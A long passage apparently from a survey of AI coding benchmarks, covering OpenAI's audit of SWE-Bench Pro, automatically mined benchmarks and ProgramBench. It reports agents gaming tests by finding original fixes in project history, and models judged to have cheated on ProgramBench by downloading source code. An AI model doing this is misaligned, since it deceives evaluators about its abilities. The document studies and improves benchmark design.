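OpenAI reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public set in eight months, or from about 170 solved tasks to 587. The starting figure matches the score of GPT-5 (medium) with a 50-turn limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released soon afterwards, solved 43.6% with more turns. Measured from that score, progress is still very fast, but the gain is about 37 points instead of 57.

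The agent software (the program that lets a model read files and run commands) also affects the score. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, compared a plain command-line agent with Codex, OpenAI's agent software. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, scored 37.4% with the plain agent and 52.1% with Codex. The choice of agent software can also change which model is ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5% with the plain agent, but GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4% in the scores that the two companies reported.

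CAIS also found agents looking up the original fixes in the project's later history or on GitHub, and blocked both routes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

OpenAI began its audit of the 731 public tasks with an automated filter that examined the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two reviews.

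In the agent-assisted review, AI agents inspected each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the repository, which helped them distinguish a real omission from a detail that nearby code would make clear. A researcher made the final judgment that 200 tasks were broken, or 27.4% of the public set. The human review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

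The faults fall into four types, which push scores in different directions.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| overly strict test | correct code fails because of an unstated implementation detail | lowers them |
| underspecified description | the tests check behaviour that the description omits | lowers them |
| misleading description | the text points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | lowers them |
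| low-coverage test | incomplete code passes | raises them |

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in the same task.

The true number of broken tasks could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. But the engineers knew they were looking at suspicious tasks, which may have made them stricter. OpenAI also reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, but doesn't explain why 37 flagged tasks are then missing from the count of 249. Perhaps the engineers thought the faults in those tasks were minor.

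OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its label for each task, just as it had not for SWE-bench Verified.

Scale AI does not seem to have replied publicly to the audit. In October 2026, the Scale Labs page did not mention it and still listed the top models' scores as around 23%, although its leaderboard showed one at 61.5%.

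### How models pass broken tasks

If all the broken tasks were impossible, no model could score above 72.6% by the agent-assisted count or 65.9% by the engineers' count. A model can score 80.3% because a "broken" task is one whose result is unreliable, and such a task can still be easy to pass.

Low-coverage tests explain part of the excess. The table assumes that a model solved every sound task, passed every task whose main fault was low coverage, and failed every other broken task.

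| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks with mainly low-coverage tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Highest possible total | 561 (76.7%) | 551 (75.4%) |
| Further passes needed to reach 587 | 26 | 36 |

So a model that scored 80.3% must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks whose tests or descriptions should have made them harder to pass. It could have guessed a conventional function name, copied the style of nearby code, memorized the original fix, or found that fix in the project's history.

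Later scores are even harder to explain. Morph cites a collection of vendor-reported results in which Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89.9%, or about 657 tasks. By the same calculation, it passed at least 96 of the 170 tasks that the agent-assisted review flagged as unfair to models, or at least 106 of the 180 that the engineers labeled unfair.

An unfair task can also raise one model's score relative to another's. If the tests require a name that the task description omits, a model that can recall the project passes while an equally skilled model that has never seen it fails. Subtracting 30% from every score would not correct for this.

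### Two more audits

OpenAI's filter relied partly on failed attempts, so, like the audit of SWE-bench Verified, it may have missed lenient tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, in which lenient tests were the most common fault. One NodeBB task is to let people register with an invitation but no email address. Both tests still supply an email address, so code that still requires one could pass. Claude wrote the assessment of this task, and people would need to check the audit before its results could carry as much weight as the engineers' labels.

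Datacurve, the company behind a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, drew 30 random tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether the answers worked. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong answers and rejected 24% of the correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported the results in May 2026.

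If *t* is the share of a model's answers that are really correct, these rates give

$$\text{measured score} = 0.76\,t + 0.085\,(1-t)$$

At a true rate of about 26%, the two errors cancel out, so the early scores near that level could have been roughly right even with bad tests. The tests would increasingly underestimate stronger models. A model with a true rate of 61% would score only 50%, and a perfect model would score 76%.

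Some models have scored above 76%, so the rates can't apply to every model. Datacurve's sample is less informative than its size might suggest, because the 900 answers per benchmark come from only 30 tasks, and one faulty task affects 30 answers. Datacurve also has an interest in showing that its own tests are better.

The two audits measured different things, which could explain why their findings seem to conflict on whether leniency or strictness is the bigger problem. A lenient test changes a score only when a model submits an incomplete answer. If the models usually submitted complete answers, most of the lenient tests that the LessWrong audit found would not have affected Datacurve's figures.

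### Finding requirements the description leaves out

Having five engineers review each of hundreds of tasks is expensive, and newer methods try to find unstated requirements automatically. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) gives a language model a task's description and hidden tests. The model then judges whether the tests would accept every valid solution from hypothetical competent developers who know the repository but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix.

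A detail counts as settled if the description states it or leaves only one reasonable choice. Suppose the lending library's maintainers ask for an error when someone enters a negative daily rate, and the hidden test requires the message "Rate must be positive". The error is settled, but its wording is one of many valid choices, so the test is too strict. The test would be fair if a requirements section gave the exact message.

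The hard part is deciding what counts as reasonable. If every other error in the lending library had the form "X must be positive", a careful developer might well choose the expected words. A judge working from the description and tests alone could miss this, which is why OpenAI let its agents read the repository. An unstated function name is easier to detect. A program could list the names that the tests import but that appear in neither the description nor the existing code. That would catch pylint's `get_annotation` but not the error message.

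*TestJack* (2026) describes an audit that looks for behaviour in the reference solution that the tests don't check. The tests are at fault only if the task required that behaviour. If a sentence in the description states the requirement, quoting it is enough to show this. For implied requirements, the audit measures what fraction of the models that passed the original tests usually skipped the behaviour.

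If most models skipped a requirement, the description may be ambiguous. But models can also share a weakness, such as ignoring unusual inputs. The paper acknowledges that its ambiguous group can include clear requirements that most models miss.

### Tasks written for testing

DeepSWE follows the approach that OpenAI now recommends. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks in five languages from 91 active open-source repositories. Its authors wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no merged fix for a model to memorize. They also wrote a grading program for each task that checks observable behaviour and does not require a particular implementation.

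The tasks are somewhat less realistic because no user asked for these changes and no maintainer had to accept them, so they reflect what the task writers considered a good test. The models may also know the surrounding projects from training, and the tasks can leak once people publish solutions.

Writing tasks by hand also limits their number. At a score near 50%, the margin of error is about ±9 percentage points for 113 independent tasks, compared with less than ±4 for SWE-Bench Pro's public set. The wide spread of repositories partly compensates for the small number of tasks, because the tasks have less in common.

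Tasks written from scratch can also have incomplete descriptions. *TestJack* points out that task writers routinely omit requirements they expect any reader to infer. Someone who has just written both the solution and the tests may find it especially hard to notice what a newcomer wouldn't know.

### Tests that adapt to the answer

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* keeps the instructions short and changes the grading instead. In its example, the Google Books task, SWE-Bench Pro's description has 6,008 characters and about 39 names from the code, while the version in the style of Senior SWE-Bench is a 639-character chat message with no code names.

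Fixed tests could not grade such a task fairly, because they would have to call functions whose names the model chooses. An AI validation agent therefore writes tests for each submission, following experts' instructions. If one model called its function `fetch_google_book` and another called it `lookup_google`, the agent could adapt the test to each name and check the same behaviour.

This makes the instructions more realistic but the results somewhat less reproducible. Two models may face different tests, so a difference in their scores could come from the agent. If the agent adapts too closely to a submission, it may accept a design that doesn't fulfill the purpose of the request. Replacing the agent with a newer model could also change old scores. Snorkel AI publishes the dataset on GitHub, so other researchers can examine the tasks, but future models may also be trained on them.

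The benchmark's main score counts "tasteful" solutions, which must pass the tests, be less than twice a reference length, and score well enough on several measures of quality. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 24.0%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 with 19.4% and GPT-5.5 with 16.0%. These figures aren't comparable with SWE-Bench Pro's, since working code can fail here for being badly written.

The tests can also check important practices of the codebase that the instructions never state. Snorkel AI defends this on the grounds that a senior engineer should notice such practices. This is reasonable if the existing code makes the practice clear. Otherwise, the task is underspecified in the same way as the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and the realistic style of the instructions makes the underspecification harder to detect.

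### Private company code

Private code protects best against contamination and is close to the work companies pay for. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark built on production code licensed from companies, with tasks such as billing, tax calculations and moving customers between systems.

Such code is hard to obtain, and Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and agent software, running each combination eight times per task, for 640 runs in total. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, succeeding in 31 of 80 runs (38.8%). Repeating the runs helps measure how consistently a model handles these ten tasks, but not whether the tasks are typical. Replacing a single task could change a model's score by up to ten percentage points.

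Privacy also means that only Scale AI and the people it gives access to can check the commercial set's tests. OpenAI audited only SWE-Bench Pro's public set, but Scale AI built the commercial set with the same combination of existing tests and human-written requirements, so its tasks may well have similar faults. The code may still end up in training data, too. Testing a model through its developer's online service sends the developer parts of the code, and the benchmark's owner has to trust the developer not to train on them.

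Ganhotra raises the same objection to benchmarks that AI companies keep entirely private. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without giving other companies' results or explaining how it chose and checked the tasks. Ganhotra argues that companies should publish the same evidence for these scores as for scores on public benchmarks, including audit results and any hidden requirements in the tests.

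## SWEE-Bench, SWA-Bench and SWE-rebench: mining many repositories automatically

Hand-written tasks and licensed company code protect benchmarks such as DeepSWE and Real-SWE from contamination but keep them small. Automatically collecting ordinary merged fixes also brings in the faults in their tests, but it can draw on hundreds of repositories and add new tasks every month. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) describes one such system, SetupAgent, and the two benchmarks built with it.

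### Why old code is hard to run

Programs can easily download issues and merged fixes from GitHub, but getting a project's tests to run on the code as it stood before each fix is much harder. Suppose the lending library's 2021 version uses a public package of holiday dates but doesn't specify which release. An installer run today would fetch the newest release, in which the function the code calls may have a new name. The tests would then fail for a reason unrelated to the bug. The old code may also need an older Python or a system program that only the developers' notes mention.

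People can solve these problems, but they have to do it for every project, and often for several versions of each. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 200 hours of manual setup for SWE-Gym, a set of tasks from 11 repositories. At that rate, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to set up the 366 repositories in SWEE-Bench, the larger of SetupAgent's two benchmarks. This manual work is the main reason SWE-bench covers only 12 repositories.

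### How SetupAgent works, and what it loses

SetupAgent first looks for instructions in the project's README, its contributor guide, any web pages they link to, and the configuration files for GitHub's automated tests. A language model extracts the installation and test commands from these. The installer ignores any package version released after the issue's date, so the setup matches what was available then.

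SetupAgent then runs the commands in a clean container, an isolated environment with its own software. If something fails, the model uses the error message to change the commands, for example by adding a missing package, up to four times. Finally, the model checks the output to see whether the tests ran, and a parser counts the results. SetupAgent accepts the setup only if at least 95% of the tests pass.

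SWEE-Bench started from the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages. SWA-Bench, which is meant to contain applications instead of libraries, started from a list of popular Python applications and a list of 50 Python projects from an earlier study. The percentages show the loss at each step.

| Step | SWEE-Bench | Lost | SWA-Bench | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects on the starting list | 8,000 | – | 475 | – |
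| Repository found on GitHub | 7,057 | 12% | 440 | 7% |
| Left after preprocessing | 5,097 | 28% | 427 | 3% |
| Permissive licence | 3,800 | 25% | 227 | 47% |
| At least one merged fix with an issue and tests | 2,377 | 37% | 154 | 32% |
| Setup works for the newest such fix | 514 | 78% | 44 | 71% |
| Fixes collected from these repositories | 2,115 | – | 1,527 | – |
| Setup works for that version | 1,513 | 28% | 893 | 42% |
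| At least one test goes from failing to passing | 885 | 42% | 535 | 40% |

Even after automation, setup removes a larger share of the remaining repositories than any other step. However, SetupAgent needed only 76 minutes to try all 154 SWA-Bench candidates. The files for automatic testing were the most useful source of instructions. With only those files, SetupAgent could set up 33 of the 44 repositories, compared with 15 when it had only the text files. Without the repair step, it could set up 11.

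Vergopoulos and colleagues examined five of SetupAgent's failures from SWA-Bench. In three, the only documented way to test the application was to start further containers, which SetupAgent does not support. Applications that depend on a running database or web server are often tested this way, so SWA-Bench probably lacks many of the applications that differ most from libraries.

It also includes quite a few libraries, such as Pillow (image processing), click (command-line interfaces) and PyJWT (login tokens). Libraries supply at least 163 of the 535 tasks, or 30%. Some of these libraries probably came from the list of 50 general Python projects.

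### How the new tasks differ

The table gives averages, except for the stars.

| | SWEE-Bench | SWA-Bench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 366 | 44 | 12 |
| Median GitHub stars | 365 | – | 16,000 |
| Lines of code in the project | 14,800 | 112,000 | 321,000 |
| Words in the issue | 125 | 240 | 181 |
| Files changed by the fix | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Lines changed by the fix | 170 | 104 | 41 |

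SWEE-Bench's projects are much smaller and less popular than SWE-bench's, although one sentence in the paper describes them as older, more popular and larger. No repository supplies more than nine of SWEE-Bench's tasks, so none can dominate the score as Django does in SWE-bench.

The paper's abstract describes the new issues as less detailed and of lower quality. That fits SWEE-Bench, whose issues are short. SWA-Bench's issues are longer than SWE-bench's and contain more code and error messages. They share less text with the eventual fix, which the team takes as a sign of lower quality, but a bug report can be good without hinting at the solution.

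The team tested AutoCodeRover, a coding agent, with three models from 2024 on 535 tasks from each benchmark.

| Model | SWEE-Bench | SWA-Bench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.1% | 10.2% | 16.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.9% | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0% | 8.4% | 8.2% |

The "up to 40% lower" success rates in the abstract refer to GPT-4o's drop from 16.6% to 10.2%, or from about 89 solved tasks to 55. That drop is too large to be easily explained by chance, but all the other differences from SWE-bench in the table could be.

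### What could explain GPT-4o's lower score

The size of the fix is the obvious candidate. Within each benchmark, GPT-4o's success correlated most strongly with the number of lines in the reference solution, at between −0.28 and −0.40. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, where an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the tasks that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, but under 10% of those that needed more than 100 lines or at least three files.

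SWEE-Bench's fixes are at least as large as SWA-Bench's, yet GPT-4o did almost as well on SWEE-Bench as on SWE-bench. SWEE-Bench's much smaller codebases may make up for the larger fixes, since an agent has less code to search. This is a guess, because Vergopoulos and colleagues do not report how codebase size correlates with success.

Description quality explains less. The number of words, code blocks and error messages had no clear relationship with success. Issues that included the names of the files to change were somewhat easier, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.19, but these names appear about as often in SWA-Bench's issues as in SWE-bench's.

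Any explanation must also account for GPT-4o mini, which did no worse on SWA-Bench. GPT-4o mini may solve only the easiest tasks, while GPT-4o may also solve moderately hard ones. The easiest tasks could be equally common in all three benchmarks, and the moderately hard ones could be rarer in SWA-Bench. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have memorized more of SWE-bench than GPT-4o mini did. Comparing tasks matched for fix size and codebase size would help distinguish these explanations.

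### Before and after the training cutoff

If memorization raises scores, a model should do worse on fixes that developers proposed after its training data ends. Vergopoulos and colleagues could test this on their new benchmarks but not on SWE-bench, where all the tasks are too old.

| Model | Training data ends | SWA-Bench, before → after | SWEE-Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12.2% → 7.2% | 15.4% → 15.2% |
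| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 9.4% → 7.2% | 8.2% → 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | July 2024 | 11.0% → 9.1% | 13.6% → 9.8% |

Only GPT-4o's drop on SWA-Bench is statistically significant, with a 2.7% probability of occurring by chance. If GPT-4o had solved two more of the 249 newer tasks, that probability would have been about 5%. In six independent comparisons, at least one would be below 5% by chance about a quarter of the time. Newer tasks may also be harder for other reasons, such as growing codebases.

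The team suggests that SWEE-Bench shows no such fall for GPT-4o because its little-known projects are less likely to be in training data. This is plausible, but the difference between the two falls (5.0 points against 0.2) could be due to chance. A project's star count also had almost no correlation with success within either benchmark. *The Recall Trap* found no correlation either, but it covered only popular projects. SWEE-Bench's result is more informative because its projects range from 0 to 25,000 stars, although the result comes from one agent and one 2024 model.

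Zhang and colleagues compared new tasks from SWE-bench's own repositories with new tasks from other projects. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent solved 23.0% of the 216 tasks from SWE-bench's repositories and 18.9% of the 1,103 others, even though the SWE-bench codebases were on average more than three times as large. The difference could be chance, but its direction fits the stronger evidence from *The SWE-Bench Illusion* that models are unusually familiar with these projects.

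### Two benchmarks that keep adding tasks

SWE-bench-Live, from Microsoft, and SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, have both added tasks since their first releases, as EvoCodeBench was meant to do.

SWE-bench-Live started with 2,609 Python repositories that had more than 1,000 stars and an open-source licence. Its setup agent works interactively, typing commands and reading the results. The first release, in 2025, had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories. An update that June raised this to 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories, according to the project's website (SWE-bench-Live, 2025). In January 2026 the team released a version covering several programming languages, including Java, Go and Rust, and tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on it (SWE-bench-Live, 2026).

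More repositories do not guarantee an even spread of domains. In the first release, 31% of the tasks come from development and operations tools and 21% from AI projects, while only nine tasks come from desktop software. Of the 106 cloud tasks, 102 come from one program that checks Amazon configuration files. The domain labels are as debatable as in the earlier benchmarks. For example, the cryptocurrency trading program Freqtrade is labelled an AI project here, while DomainEval listed it under Cryptography.

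*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) is larger, starting with about 450,000 pull requests from over 30,000 Python repositories. A language model wrote up to three installation recipes for each version of a project, and at least one task worked in 31% of the repositories. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, intended mainly for training coding agents. The benchmark itself is a selection of 294 tasks from 169 repositories, all based on issues from 2025.

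That selection favours small tasks. It excludes fixes that change more than three files or contain more than 500 words, as well as tasks a model rated as difficult. It also excludes tasks whose tests fail on the old code because of a missing import or attribute. This should remove many tests that require an unstated name, such as pylint's `get_annotation`.

### Dating the tasks

The SWE-rebench leaderboard marks a model's score in red as possibly contaminated if the model was released after any of the issues it was tested on. This is stricter than using the training cutoff, because developers usually stop collecting training data before a release. GPT-5.4's version is dated 5 March 2026, so every task from February 2026 counts as possibly contaminated for it, although its training data probably ended earlier.

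SWE-bench-Live's first release included issues from January 2024 onwards, so later models could have seen many of them in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when most of those issues were already public. Its success rate was roughly level across issues from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, so there is no sign that it had memorized the older tasks, but few of the issues were recent enough for a clean comparison.

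Both teams found much lower scores on their benchmarks than on SWE-bench Verified. With the same agent and settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of Verified and 19.3% of SWE-bench-Live. The model solved only 23.0% of the new tasks from SWE-bench's own repositories, so unfamiliar projects cannot explain most of this gap. Part of it is probably due to human reviewers having removed unclear and unfair tasks from Verified, and memorized fixes may account for some of the rest.

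Comparing two versions of DeepSeek-V3 avoids some of this problem. The March 2025 version beat the December 2024 version by 39.7% to 35.2% on Verified, but scored slightly lower on SWE-rebench's tasks from March and April 2025 (21.3% against 21.9%). The improvement on Verified may be partly due to contamination or to tuning for that kind of task. But the newer set has only about 105 tasks, which is too few to reliably detect a real improvement of a few points.

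### Automatic quality checks

Because 21,000 tasks are too many to review by hand, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the human ratings behind SWE-bench Verified to label each new task for clarity, difficulty and the fairness of its tests. They checked the labels on 413 tasks that humans had rated.

| Fault or feature | Tasks that humans marked | Share the model found | Overall accuracy |
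|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear issue | 84 | 20% | 79% |
| Faulty tests | 180 | 42% | 67% |
| More than an hour's work | 100 | 71% | 81% |

The model's 79% accuracy on clarity is slightly below the 80% that a program would have scored by calling every issue clear. The model missed four out of five unclear issues and more than half of the faulty tests. Its difficulty label is much better, and is the only one of the three labels included in the published criteria for the 294-task benchmark.

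Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) replaced this method in *SWE-rebench V2*, which extended the collection to 32,079 tasks in 20 languages. The pipeline now keeps a task only if three different models all rate the issue description as adequate. Requiring agreement removes more unclear issues but also discards some good ones, which matters little with 580,000 candidates. The pipeline also runs each task's tests three times and drops the task if the results vary.

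The judges follow the rubric that OpenAI's reviewers used for SWE-bench Verified, but those reviewers missed some serious mismatches between descriptions and tests. The team therefore labels tasks for overly strict tests and lists the names and inputs of the functions the tests call. Doubtful tasks stay in the collection, but users can exclude them with these labels.

### Scores from different months

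The newest detailed scores, from the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard, cover 57 tasks from February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%, and the open model GLM-5 reached 62.8%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports a later batch of 110 tasks covering March, April and part of May.

The same models had scored much lower on the January tasks. The January figures come from the leaderboard's notes, Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026), and AI-Radar.

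| Model | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% | +17.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

The 16-point rise in these models' scores in a month was not all due to better models. In February the team removed the limit of 80 steps per task, stopped giving the models worked examples, and supplied function names for some tasks. All three changes could affect scores, and the tasks were also different.

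Two earlier months give a better idea of how much the tasks matter. Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.5% in December and 46.7% in January, and the team mentioned no change of method in its January notes, so a new set of tasks can apparently move a score by about ten points.

Rankings also change. According to the January notes, Kimi K2 Thinking "substantially outperforms" Kimi K2.5, with a lead of almost six points, but in February Kimi K2.5 led by one point.

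The leaderboard's error margins can hide this problem. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 65.3% has a standard error of 0.66 points, but that only measures how much the score varies when the model repeats the same 57 tasks. Using a different 57 tasks would add a standard error of about six points, so the reported error is a poor guide to how the model would score next month.

The safest comparison is between models tested on the same tasks. Readers can do this by choosing a range of dates on the leaderboard, but it stops testing older models, so GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 have no February scores. Another option is to take the average gain of models tested in both months and subtract it from the later scores. But the gains in the table range from 13 to 21 points, so this correction could easily be wrong by several points for any one model.

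Larger batches reduce the noise. With 110 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks falls to between four and five points. But a batch that covers almost three months also contains more issues that predate the newest models. By June 2026 the leaderboard's dataset had grown to 860 tasks (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*). That is enough for fairly precise scores, but most of those tasks are too old to protect against contamination in a new model.

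### Issues and fixes written by AI

Another possible drawback of recent tasks is that models are likely to write a growing share of the issues and fixes these benchmarks collect, as more developers use coding agents. The published filters for SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live check dates, licences, tests and length, but not whether a person or a model wrote the text. Neither 2025 paper measures the share of AI-written material, so the size of the effect is unknown.

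Using a model to write parts of a task could push scores in either direction. A model that writes a bug report after reading the code may name the faulty file and suggest a fix, which would make the task easier. If a model also wrote the reference solution and its tests, the tests may favour that model's usual choice of names and error messages. Related models would then have an advantage even if they had never seen the task, so a date limit would not prevent it.

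*SWE-rebench V2* also includes more than 120,000 tasks based on pull requests without a linked issue. A language model wrote each task's description from the developers' summary and the code change, and the team tries to filter out descriptions that reveal the solution. These tasks are for training, but researchers could measure how such descriptions affect scores by generating similar ones for tasks that already have a human-written issue and testing the same models on both versions.

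For ordinary issues, researchers could start by counting the fixes that carry signatures some coding agents leave in a project's history. This would give only a minimum for the number of model-written fixes, because developers can remove the signatures or paste in a model's text under their own names. Comparing scores on signed and unsigned fixes from the same month would at least show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

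## ProgramBench and RealBench: rebuilding whole programs

In SWE-rebench and similar benchmarks, the model changes an existing program, so it inherits most of the design. In ProgramBench and RealBench, it has to write the whole program. ProgramBench leaves every design decision to the model, while RealBench provides a detailed plan.

Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026). The model gets a compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the program's documentation. It must write source code, in any language, that reproduces the program's behavior.

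### From a repository to a sealed program

Yang and colleagues looked for GitHub repositories that produce a standalone program, mostly in compiled languages such as C, C++, Go and Rust. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in a simple agent program called mini-SWE-agent, worked out how to build each one. The final 200 repositories range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code and include the FFmpeg video tools, the SQLite database and the PHP interpreter.

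ProgramBench did not require repositories to have their own tests, and 59 of its 200 have none. DevEval did require tests, which removed most of its candidates. But ProgramBench only accepts programs that work without the internet, which ruled out a chess client that finds opponents on a website. It still includes eighteen networking tools, because the model can test them against a server on the same machine.

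Most of the programs are tools that programmers write for other programmers. General command-line utilities account for 79 tasks and developer tools for 60, together 70% of the benchmark. Security, databases and compression have seven tasks each. More than half of the programs (107) are in Rust, according to *bencalvert04/programbench*, a version of the benchmark for use with other testing software.

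The model works in a container that holds the program, its documentation and any test files the model could not reasonably make itself, such as images. File permissions let the model run the program but not read its machine code, so the model cannot decompile it. The team copies the program into a fresh container because early containers still held build files and caches that revealed parts of the source.

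### Tests written by an agent

An agent also writes the hidden tests. It can read the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, and it measures line coverage as it works so it can write tests for lines not yet covered. Asking for a full set of tests in a single prompt produced about 28 per program. Working from coverage produced far more, and the finished benchmark has a median of 770 per program. About a fifth of the tests come from the projects' own test suites.

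One test for the compression tool zstd compresses random bytes and checks that `zstd --test` accepts the result. It then changes a byte in the middle of the compressed file and checks that `zstd --test` reports an error.

Each test goes through three checks. An automatic checker flags weak tests, such as those that only confirm that the program exited without an error, and the agent revises them. The real program must then pass the test every time in repeated runs, and a dummy program that does nothing useful must fail it. Before the team added the automatic checker, the dummy passed an average of 18.5% of a program's tests. With the checker, it passed 3.7%, and the team deleted those tests.

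A dummy program failing the tests is weak evidence that they are thorough, since a half-finished program could still pass many of them. Coverage is better evidence, and it averages 79.7% in a sample of 100 programs, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. It is much lower for some of the largest programs, at 46.7% for FFmpeg and 13% for the documentation generator Doxygen. A model could pass every Doxygen test without reproducing most of the program.

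### What grading by behaviour solves

The tests only run the finished program and check its printed output, exit code and the files it changes. They never import a function, so they cannot require an unstated internal name, unlike the pylint test in SWE-bench Verified, which requires `get_annotation`. The same tests work whether a model writes one long file or fifty short ones, in Python or in C.

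They can still require odd details of the output. Suppose the lending library were a command-line program that printed fines without rounding. For a book six days late, it would calculate 6 × 0.20 and print 1.2000000000000002, because computers usually store 0.20 as a binary approximation. A rewrite that counted in whole cents would print 1.2 and fail an exact test, although most people would prefer its answer.

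Yang and colleagues accept this consequence. They treat the original program as the complete specification, since the model can run the same command and see the same digits. They identified five programs where such details could matter, including a calculator and a map-projection library, and found no tests that depended on them.

### Hidden commands and repeated tests

A model can copy only the behaviour it finds, and it can't see the source code. The agent that writes the tests can, so a test could cover a command that the model has no reason to try. Yang and colleagues report that they checked all 200 tasks and found no tests of undocumented commands or options.

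*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on LessWrong, gives a counterexample. The task based on seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences, tests two subcommands that the supplied documentation does not mention, including `kfreq`. A model is unlikely to implement them unless it has memorized seqtk's source code.

One such test is enough to spoil a task, because ProgramBench counts a task as resolved only if the new program passes every test. Even if every test were fair, a program that gave the right result 99.5% of the time would fail about four of 770 tests and leave the task unresolved. Yang and colleagues therefore also count "almost resolved" tasks, in which at least 95% of the tests pass.

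A commenter on the post raised another worry, that one task's test list marks 79 tests, about a tenth of the total, as ignored because the real program fails them. This looks like the filter working as intended, but it suggests that the agent often wrote the wrong expected result, so checking the tests against the real program is essential.

Duplicate tests affect the partial scores. If 300 of a program's 770 tests checked its help text in slightly different ways, a model could score 39% by reproducing the help text alone. Duplicates don't affect the count of resolved tasks, since a model must pass every test to resolve one, but they can change whether a program reaches the 95% threshold.

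Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* tries to fix this and other faults with a separate set of 50 tasks. Tests for each program come from up to 15 independent runs across five models, and a further step merges tests that check the same behaviour. AI judges look for leaks and unfair tests, AI "doctors" repair what they can, and people make the final decisions. Vetto builds such tasks itself, so it has an interest in showing that the original needs improvement. The seqtk example supports its concern about fairness, but neither critique establishes how many of the 200 tasks have serious faults.

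### Programs the models already know

Many of the programs are famous, and their source code has been public for years. The instructions tell the model to work only from a program's behaviour, even if it recognizes the program, but a model cannot set aside what it has learned in training. Models that rebuilt public projects for *E2E-SWE* sometimes produced code that overlapped heavily with the originals.

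Vetto argues that prior exposure matters less than it seems. It compares the task to the Reversal Curse, in which a model trained on a fact in one direction often can't state it in the other. A model may have read the source code of jq, a tool for processing data files, and still be unable to reproduce that code from jq's behaviour. The comparison is weak for programs that print their own names. In an early trial with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 identified a program, apparently from its help text, and downloaded the source from GitHub.

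Yang and colleagues tested for memorization by making models rebuild programs in a different language from the original. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, those of three GPT models rose by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. Stable scores do not rule out memorization, since a model that remembers how a program works can translate it. The drops could also have another cause, such as a less suitable language.

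The team blocks the internet because warnings alone did not stop models from cheating. In a trial with internet access, a panel of nine AI judges decided that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, mostly by looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, including about whether a model may read the code of outside packages stored on the machine. According to Snorkel AI (2026), the ProgramBench team has since described agents gaming the benchmark even with the internet blocked.

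### Folders and packages

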